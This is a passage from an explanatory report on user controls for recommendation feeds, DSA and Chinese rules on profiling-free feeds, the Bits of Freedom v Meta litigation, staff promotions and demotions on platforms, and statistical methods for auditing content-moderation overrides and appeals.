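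Whether this is a fault depends on what the viewer meant. A viewer who was bored with cooking videos in March but enjoys them again in May should see them again, whereas someone trying to stop gambling needs the feed to keep applying her earlier choice, especially when she lapses. A single button doesn't let viewers specify which they want, and TikTok's is also hard to find because it appears only after a long press or in the "Share" menu. Mozilla suggests that platforms label them by their result, for example "Block future recommendations on this topic", so that people know what the buttons do.

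### Controls that platforms added in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have since moved towards letting people name topics. In 2025 TikTok promoted sliders for seeing more or less of broad subjects, and keyword filters that also catch related words. In November it added a slider for AI-generated videos. Instagram already let people reset their recommendations, and in December 2025 it introduced "Your Algorithm", an editable list of the subjects Instagram infers a person likes in short videos. YouTube began testing a feed that people adjust by typing what they want. Since February 2026, users of Threads, Meta's text-based network, have been able to ask for more or less of something by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". The effect lasts three days.

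These controls solve part of the problem with "not interested", because viewers no longer have to wait for a bad video before objecting to it. An editable list also shows them what the ranker has inferred. But turning down a slider may not remove a topic entirely, and a request that expires after three days suits a passing mood better than an addiction. Kaplan and colleagues tested only skipping and "Not Interested", so their results don't show how well TikTok's sliders work. Researchers could use the same method to find out by having their accounts adjust the sliders too.

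### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria that determine what people see and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, Article 27(3) requires it to let users switch between them "at any time", with a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the service where the posts are ordered. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommender at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

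A feed is based on profiling if a system selects and ranks posts by learning from what the person likes, interacts with or spends time on, as the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). A feed that isn't based on profiling doesn't have to be chronological. TikTok's, for example, shows videos that are popular in the viewer's area and around the world.

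China's rules, which four regulators issued and which took effect on 1 March 2022, go further as written. They require providers of algorithmic recommendations to offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch the recommendations off. Once a user switches them off, the provider must stop them immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them. The rules aren't limited to very large platforms, and the right to delete tags is closer to Instagram's editable list than to anything in Article 38.

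The same rules require companies to set up ways for staff to intervene manually, and to give content that fits "mainstream values" prominent places, such as the first screen and lists of trending searches. A user in China who refuses a feed based on her own habits therefore still can't opt out of what the state wants everyone to see.

### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed in 2025. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond reports in *Neem de macht over je tijdlijn* (2026) that the setting switched back to the algorithmic feed every time people closed the app or website. Shortly before the national election of October 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order against this.

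The court ruled for the group on 2 October. It found that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate action, and that users don't undo this choice merely by moving to another part of the app. Making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that the court treated this as both a breach of the rules on recommenders and a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 of the DSA forbids.

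The court gave Meta two weeks to keep users' choices when they moved around the platform or reopened it, and to make the choice easy to reach on the pages where it was missing or hidden, such as Instagram's Reels section. The penalty was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

Meta replied that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, points out that these arguments together would have meant no change. Another ruling gave Meta until 31 December, and Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling.

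Meta appealed, but withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would pursue them in full proceedings. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*). The judges thought the old maximum was too weak an incentive because Meta would have reached it in 50 days at €100,000 a day.

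The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that many people wouldn't understand the small downward arrow beside "For You" that leads to the other feed in Instagram's iPhone app. It found it plausible that users recognise a common symbol for a menu. Neither side's argument shows how many people find the menu. YouTube's "not interested" button is also in a drop-down menu, and nearly half the people in the American survey had never heard of it. Asking 100 Instagram users to switch feeds would have produced better evidence than either side's opinion.

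Bits of Freedom had also complained that the feed without profiling had fewer functions. The courts didn't rule on this because the group hadn't based a claim on it. The issue could matter a great deal, since a platform can discourage users from choosing that feed by making it unpleasant to use as easily as by failing to remember their choice.

Checking whether Meta followed the orders took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes testing the apps repeatedly and finding different interfaces on different accounts. The group often couldn't tell whether it was seeing a bug, one of Meta's experiments or a refusal to comply. At least 4% of users still had the old version two months after the launch. By August the group thought Meta was following all the orders. A regulator could avoid this testing by requiring a platform to report what share of its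 users sees each version.

The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the ruling doesn't set a stricter national standard and that the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on the DSA. In May 2026 Coimisiún na Meán opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram make the choice too hard or manipulate people away from it. Meta has asked the Irish High Court to stop the investigations, according to Echo Live's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*.

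The European Commission, which leads enforcement against the largest platforms, hadn't published an interpretation of Article 27(3) when Fabbri wrote in July 2026. It had sought outside experts in 2025 to find out how often people use these controls.

### What a chronological feed does to people

In the best-known experiment on chronological feeds, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta around the 2020 US election. From more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had consented, they switched a random subset to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but almost 50% less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

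The participants didn't choose the chronological feed, so the results are weak evidence about people who would. They also used the platform less, which shows why a company that earns money from attention might not want the setting to persist. A right to a chronological feed shouldn't be presented as a cure for misinformation, because the algorithm was keeping some of it out.

During the experiment behind that last comparison, Facebook was running emergency measures that changed its normal algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) found that the share of misinformation in users' views fell by about a quarter while these measures were in force. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse than it would have against Facebook's ordinary ranking.

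Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching off the feed algorithm on X, formerly Twitter, reverses its effects. They assigned almost 5,000 US users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who moved to the chronological feed did not shift in the opposite direction. One reason appears to be that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. People who want to leave a personalised feed may need help reviewing the accounts they follow, as well as a way to switch the algorithm off.

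### When people click on things they don't want

Controls would matter less if clicks always reflected what people wanted. Milli and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in a 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. They collected posts from each user's algorithmic feed and from the chronological feed the user would otherwise have seen, then asked the user about the posts without saying which feed they came from.

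The algorithm favoured angry posts and attacks on political opponents. Among the political posts it selected, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selections overall, but not its political ones. So the algorithm was good at finding posts people would react to, but in politics these often weren't the posts they wanted.

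Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but the new ranking risked showing people more from their own side. This gives some support to YouTube's warning about echo chambers. But the warning applies to any ranking that gives people what they ask for, and the alternative is to rank by their least considered reactions.

A survey answer isn't necessarily more honest than a click. People may say they want documentaries because it sounds better, then enjoy the comedy. A platform can allow for this by treating a general survey answer as one more prediction in the score, and treating a specific instruction, such as "no betting", as binding. Giving the instruction takes the viewer a little effort, but the platform then knows what to do when her wishes and her behaviour conflict.

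### TikTok's staff promotions

Staff can promote a post that the ranker has placed too low. In January 2023 Forbes reported on internal TikTok documents about "heating", in which employees pushed chosen videos into people's feeds until the videos reached a set number of views. Viewers saw no label showing that these videos had been promoted. The stated purposes included attracting influencers, spreading important information and promoting good videos that the algorithm had not recommended widely.

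Some TikTok employees used the button to heat their own accounts and those of people they knew, and one of these accounts received more than three million views. TikTok had documented rules for heating, but they were not enough to prevent favouritism by the people applying them.

TikTok said that only a few people in the US could approve promotions there, and that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of videos in the feed. According to the internal documents, heated videos received 1–2% of daily views. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of videos and the second is a share of views. If 20 videos in every million received 1.5% of all views, they would get 750 times as many views as they would if views were spread evenly. The share of views matters more to an author competing for attention.

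### Google's manual actions

Google's employees can demote a website or remove it from search results if it breaks the company's published spam policies. This is called a manual action. Through Search Console, its free service for website operators, Google tells the owner which policy the site broke and often gives examples of the offending pages. The owner can fix the problem and send a reconsideration request that explains what went wrong and what has changed. A person at Google reviews it, usually within days or weeks.

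In 2011 The New York Times found that thousands of paid links were pushing the retailer J.C. Penney up Google's results. After the newspaper asked about the links, Google manually lowered the retailer's rankings, and within two hours it fell from first place to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage". In 2012 Google also applied its rules to the page for its own Chrome browser, lowering its ranking for at least 60 days after a marketing campaign had paid bloggers who linked to it.

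This is close to a normal appeal, with a published rule, a notice and a second review. But it is available only when an employee has made a decision about a particular site. A site that loses visitors after an algorithm change gets no manual action, so it has nothing to ask Google to reconsider, even if its loss is larger.

A fair process can also enforce a disputed rule. Google uses manual actions against "site reputation abuse", where a well-known website publishes a partner's pages to take advantage of the site's good ranking. A newspaper can use a reconsideration request to establish that it didn't break the rule, but not to change the rule. News publishers say the policy punishes a legitimate source of income, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether it treats them fairly.

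### Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook's staff prepared temporary "break glass" measures for the 2020 election. One gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers, which normally had little influence on the feed. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to this change days after the vote, as false claims of fraud spread. According to The New York Times, outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan ones such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less so.

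Speed was an advantage because a false claim about an election can do damage in a day. Bagchi and colleagues' result suggests that the measures reduced misinformation. Some employees wanted to keep the changed feed, but Facebook said it had always intended the measures to be temporary.

The record was much weaker than Google's. Facebook didn't publish the scores or tell publishers it was using them, and the public found out from journalists. A small partisan site that lost half its readers that week had no way to find out why. Nobody outside the company could have pointed out an error in a publisher's score.

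### When staff should step in

Rankers make some mistakes that only outside intervention can correct. A video that nobody sees gets no likes, so the ranker never learns that people would have enjoyed it. This is the selective labels problem again, and the baker is in the same position as the refused borrower. A platform can reduce the problem by showing every new video to a small random audience. This is fairer than letting employees choose which videos to promote, and it produces better evidence because employees' favourites aren't representative of overlooked videos.

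Promoting an item by hand is easier to justify when the platform has information the ranker lacks, such as an evacuation order for a town about to flood. The order is too urgent to wait for data on how people react to it, and reactions would be the wrong measure anyway. The platform can label the notice and let it expire after the flood, so it has little reason to hide the promotion.

Choosing which influencers to promote has none of that urgency. A platform may legitimately promote influencers it wants to attract, but it should tell viewers that a person chose the video. The employee who proposes a promotion shouldn't be able to approve it, and the log should record who proposed it, who approved it, the reason and the number of views given. These checks would have made it much harder for TikTok's staff to promote their friends.

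Demotions need more safeguards because they take away an existing audience. Platforms also have a better reason for secrecy here, since spammers would exploit an exact description of how they are detected. Google keeps its detection methods private but still tells site owners which rule they broke. Facebook could have done something similar by announcing after the election which measures it had used, for how long, and what kinds of publishers lost reach, and by letting each publisher check its own score.

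## Measuring whether overrides and appeals work

An organisation can easily count its overrides and appeals, but the counts alone don't show whether its decisions got better. To find out, someone has to check decisions that nobody overrode or appealed.

### What an override rate can hide

Suppose a lender's software makes 1,000 recommendations and underwriters depart from 20 of them, an override rate of 2% of recommendations. Perhaps the software was wrong in 20 cases and the underwriters caught them all. Or perhaps it was wrong in 100, and they caught ten and also overruled ten correct recommendations. The rate is 2% either way. (A wrong recommendation here is one that a full check of the file would change, since nobody knows yet who will repay.)

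The lender can estimate how many errors the underwriters missed by having an experienced colleague re-examine a random 200 of the 980 accepted recommendations, without seeing the score or the underwriter's decision. If the underwriters caught every error, the colleague should find none. If they caught only ten of 100 errors, 90 of the 980 are still wrong, and she should find about 18.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous, but re-examining a sample of the overrides shows how many were right.

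### Why most wrong removals can survive a busy appeal system

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month, and 50,000 of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals (5,000) and 1% of the correct ones (9,500). Reviewers reverse 80% of the appealed removals that were wrong (4,000) and 5% of those that were correct (475).

The platform can now report 4,475 reversals from 14,500 appeals. This overturn rate of 31% is close to the 30% that the European Commission gives for platforms' internal appeals. But 92% of the wrong removals, 46,000 posts, still stand. In 45,000 of those cases the user never appealed. Reviewers wrongly rejected appeals in the other 1,000, so perfect reviewing would restore only 1,000 more posts.

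The overturn rate overstates the platform's error rate by a factor of six, while dividing the reversals by all removals gives 0.45%, which understates it by a factor of 11.

The overturn rate also changes for very different reasons:

| What changes | Appeals | Overturn rate | Wrong removals corrected | Correct removals undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14,500 | 31% | 4,000 of 50,000 (8%) | 475 |
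| Reviewers become lenient, reversing 95% of wrong removals and 30% of correct ones | 14,500 | 52% | 4,750 of 50,000 (9.5%) | 2,850 |
| Appealing becomes easier, so one in five wrongly treated users appeals and one in ten of the others | 105,000 | 12% | 8,000 of 50,000 (16%) | 4,750 |
| The classifier improves, so only 10,000 removals are wrong | 10,900 | 12% | 800 of 10,000 (8%) | 495 |

Lenient review produces the highest reversal rate, but three-quarters of the extra reversals restore posts that broke the rules. The easier form lowers the rate to 12% while correcting twice as many errors. A better classifier also lowers it to 12%, but because there are fewer errors to correct.

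The approval rate for appeals also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, the company behind Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals in the second half of 2025, or 47% if duplicates are left out of the total.

Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a case of this ambiguity. In late 2024, Meta roughly doubled its enforcement against adult nudity, to 66.6 million actions in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful enforcement rose at least somewhat. That seems likely, but more lenient reviewers could have produced the same pattern, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase was due to error.

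### Auditing a random sample

The platform in the example doesn't know that 50,000 of its removals are wrong. To estimate the number, it picks 2,000 of the million removals at random and has trained auditors decide each one again. They find 100 wrong, or 5%. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) ≈ 0.01

so the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%, which means between 40,000 and 60,000 wrong removals. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of removals, so 2,000 cases would be nearly as informative about 100 million.

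This margin covers only the chance involved in which posts are sampled. If the auditors wrongly object to 2% of correct removals and overlook 10% of the real errors, they will report an average error rate of 6.4% when the true rate is 5%, however many posts they check. Having two auditors judge each post separately, without knowing whether anyone appealed, reduces such mistakes, unless both learned the same misreading of a rule. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, warn in a theoretical paper, *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, that classifiers, appeal reviewers and auditors can all share a blind spot. Some of the auditors should therefore come from outside the platform.

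The audit estimates the number of errors, but the platform also needs to know how many of its 4,475 reversals were right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having someone rejudge a sample of granted appeals by the original standard, without knowing the result of the appeal. If about 11% of the sampled appeals should have failed, about 4,000 of the reversals were right. Dividing 4,000 by the audit's estimate of 50,000 errors gives a catch rate of 8%, or between 7% and 10% given the audit's margin of error.

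### What reversals can show without an audit

Reversals alone can show that a platform has missed an error target, even though the people who appeal are unrepresentative. Suppose a platform promised in advance that no more than 0.3% of its removals would be wrong, then made a million removals and reversed 4,475 of them. The promise allowed 3,000 errors, so the platform broke it unless at least 1,475 of the reversals were themselves mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this holds regardless of who appealed, because errors that nobody appealed only add to the total.

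The check can show that the platform exceeded its promised error rate, but not that it stayed within it. If the platform had promised 1%, or 10,000 wrong removals, its 4,475 reversals would be within that limit, although the true number of wrong removals is 50,000. Reviewers could also keep reversals under the limit by granting fewer appeals, so a falling number of reversals is not in itself an improvement.

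The reversals must also come from the same million removals, no matter when users appealed. If the platform counts every reversal it makes in March, it will include some posts that it removed in February. The reviewers must also have judged the same evidence as the classifier, by the same standard. If Instagram restores the nurse's photo because of the hospital leaflet she attached, Agarwal and colleagues would treat that as a new decision, since the classifier never had the leaflet. The nurse still lost her photo, so the platform should count her case when it measures harm to users, even if it leaves it out of this check.

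Reversals above the audit's upper limit of 60,000 would usually point to a faulty audit or mismatched records, rather than to worse moderation. When moderation gets worse, a sound audit finds more errors, so its limit rises too. For the same reason, a total below the limit would not be evidence of good moderation.

### What to measure

A platform that wants to judge its appeal system could collect six figures:

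| Measure | How to get it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Audit a random sample of all removals | 5% |
| Errors caught | Divide correct reversals by the estimated number of errors | 8% |
| Correct decisions spoiled | Divide mistaken reversals by the number of correct removals | 0.05% |
| Time to remedy | Measure from the removal to the restoration | 60% within an hour, the rest after 30 days |
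| Differences between groups | Calculate the other measures for each language or region | 4% wrong in one language, 14% in another |
| Repeat errors | Run restored posts through the current classifier | 400 of 500 removed again |

The same process can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In the example, 89% of reversals are correct, well above the 58% needed to break even in the earlier calculation. On those figures, reviewing appeals is worth the money, even though it leaves 92% of the errors in place.

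The median delay can be short even when many users wait a long time. For the times in the table, the median is under an hour, but four users in ten wait a month. The platform should also publish the share of wrongly removed posts that are still down after, say, a week.

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. Suppose 900,000 of the removals are in one language, with 4% wrong, and 100,000 are in another, with 14% wrong. The overall rate is 5%. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 200 posts in the smaller language, so its error rate could be from about 9% to 19%. Auditing 1,000 posts in each language narrows that range to between 12% and 16%. The platform can then estimate the overall rate by weighting the larger language's error rate at 90% and the smaller language's at 10%.

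Groups can also differ in how often they appeal. If speakers of the smaller language rarely appeal, the platform corrects fewer of the errors that affect them, even when its reviewers treat every appeal alike.

Repeat errors show whether the platform fixed what caused the wrongful removals or only restored the posts. Running 500 correctly restored posts through the classifier again a month later takes almost no effort. If the classifier would remove 400 of them again, other people who post similar pictures are probably still having them wrongly removed.

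### Randomising who gets a review

If errors fall after a platform hires more reviewers, the cause may be the reviewers or an improvement to the classifier in the same month. The platform can separate the two effects by giving the extra review to a random half of the cases.

To test a human check on removals that nobody has appealed, the platform could assign the check to a random half of them. Everyone would keep the normal right to appeal, so nobody would lose a protection because of the experiment. Some weeks later, auditors who don't know which posts got the check would judge whether each post should be up or down.

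A trial like this needs more cases than an ordinary audit. If the check reduces the share of wrong results from 5% to 4%, the auditors must examine about 6,700 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 2,000 in each group, they would miss it about two times in three.

The platform should compare everyone assigned to the check with everyone who wasn't, even if reviewers didn't get to some of the posts. If they skipped the difficult ones, counting only finished reviews would overstate the check's benefit. Grimon and Mills did this in their child protection trial, comparing all cases where the score was available with all those where it wasn't.

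Organisations can also assign cases to reviewers at random. Schechtman and colleagues suggest doing this with college advisers to separate the effect of the advisers' discretion from that of the software. In appeals, random assignment shows how consistent reviewers are. If one reviewer reverses 20% of 500 randomly assigned appeals and another reverses 35% of a different 500, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a user's result depends partly on which reviewer handles the appeal.

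Reviewing a random sample of decisions can show that the review has little effect. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, used to select 5–10% of its draft decisions at random for an extra quality review. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ames and co-authors that followed these cases through later appeals and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often a case was sent back for a new decision. Without random selection, the board could have assumed that the review helped because it had checked so many drafts.

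### Reviewers who change as they get used to a system

A short trial can mislead if reviewers behave differently after months with the software. They may start to accept whatever it recommends, stop paying attention to it, or learn when to trust it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked at 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with this problem. They propose a design in which some reviewers always see the algorithm's recommendation, some never do, and the others start or stop at different times. With three months and invented results, it could look like this:

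| Group of underwriters | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Correct decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | Score | Score | Score | 83% |
| Never assisted | No score | No score | No score | 80% |
| Starts in month 2 | No score | Score | Score | 85% |
| Starts in month 3 | No score | No score | Score | 88% |
| Stops in month 2 | Score | No score | No score | 78% |
| Stops in month 3 | Score | Score | No score | 76% |

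Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which the lender can calculate for month 3:

- The *global effect* compares underwriters who always had the score with those who never did: 83% − 80% = +3 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares those seeing it for the first time with those who never did: 88% − 80% = +8 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares those who always had it with those seeing it for the first time: 83% − 88% = −5 points.
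- The *skilling effect* compares those who have just lost it with those who never had it: 76% − 80% = −4 points.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A lender that measured only the 3-point gain would conclude that the score helps a little, when it actually helps a lot at first and most of the benefit then wears off. Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular training for such cases, or showing the recommendation only where it is likely to help. They also recommend interviewing reviewers, because the numbers can't show whether people have begun to follow the software blindly or to ignore it.

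Because of the negative skilling effect, underwriters who have to work alone when the software fails will make worse decisions than if they had never used it.

Many trials randomise case by case instead, so the same person decides with the algorithm's help in some cases and without it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* describes a Wisconsin bail trial of this kind. The researchers found no sign that earlier scores had affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. A reviewer who sees the score in only half her cases also gets used to it more slowly than she would after launch, so the trial may understate how much she will come to rely on it.

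Wang and Baiocchi's design spreads reviewers over many groups, so a lender with 12 underwriters would have only two in each. An employer that small would do better to compare reviewers who always get the score with reviewers who never do, though it would learn only the global effect. The design also assumes that the software stays the same and that reviewers don't influence one another, which is doubtful if they share an office. So far, Wang and Baiocchi have tested it in simulations rather than with real reviewers.

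A platform could test appeals the same way, by showing the classifier's original decision to some reviewers but not others and checking whether those who see it are more likely to confirm it.

### What public reports include and leave out

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for these reports. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025. Besides the figures on internal complaints mentioned earlier, they must report the share of adverse rulings from dispute bodies that they carried out.

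For automated moderation, the template includes accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Wei, Zufall and Jia had argued in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) that "accuracy" in the law should mean precision and recall. Accuracy in the usual sense can be high even when recall is low. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break a rule. Software with Facebook's recall and precision would catch 520 of them and wrongly remove about 22 other posts. It would be right about 99.95% of all posts, which rounds to 1.00, while missing nearly half the violations.

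The reported figures are hard to compare. YouTube gave a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements. The lower figure would mean that its software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations, so YouTube may be calculating recall in an unusual way. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages.

The rules also don't specify what a platform must compare its decisions with. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could count every removal that wasn't overturned as correct. The platform in the removals example could then claim 99.55% accuracy even though 5% of its removals are wrong, and it could raise that figure by rejecting more appeals. The template requires platforms to explain their indicators, so a careful reader may spot this way of counting.

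Davy criticises the EU for requiring platforms to report mostly counts of what they did and few measures of whether they were right. The new template partly addresses this, but its accuracy figures cover only automated moderation, not decisions by human moderators or appeal reviewers. It doesn't break complaints down by language or by the rule at issue. It measures the time from the complaint to the decision, which leaves out the days before the user complained and any delay in restoring the post. Platforms also don't have to report how many reversals were right or how often the same error happened again.

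In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomes people's new ability to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make about subjects such as scams. But a platform that removes twice as many posts as another may be catching more fraud or making more mistakes. Davy suggests that researchers use their right to request platform data under the DSA so they can examine the quality measures that companies already calculate internally.

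Agarwal and colleagues would also have each platform set and publish an error target in advance, so that its own reversals could prove it had missed the target. Because a platform might choose a target it could hardly miss, they would require it to publish the target its managers actually use and to explain any change.
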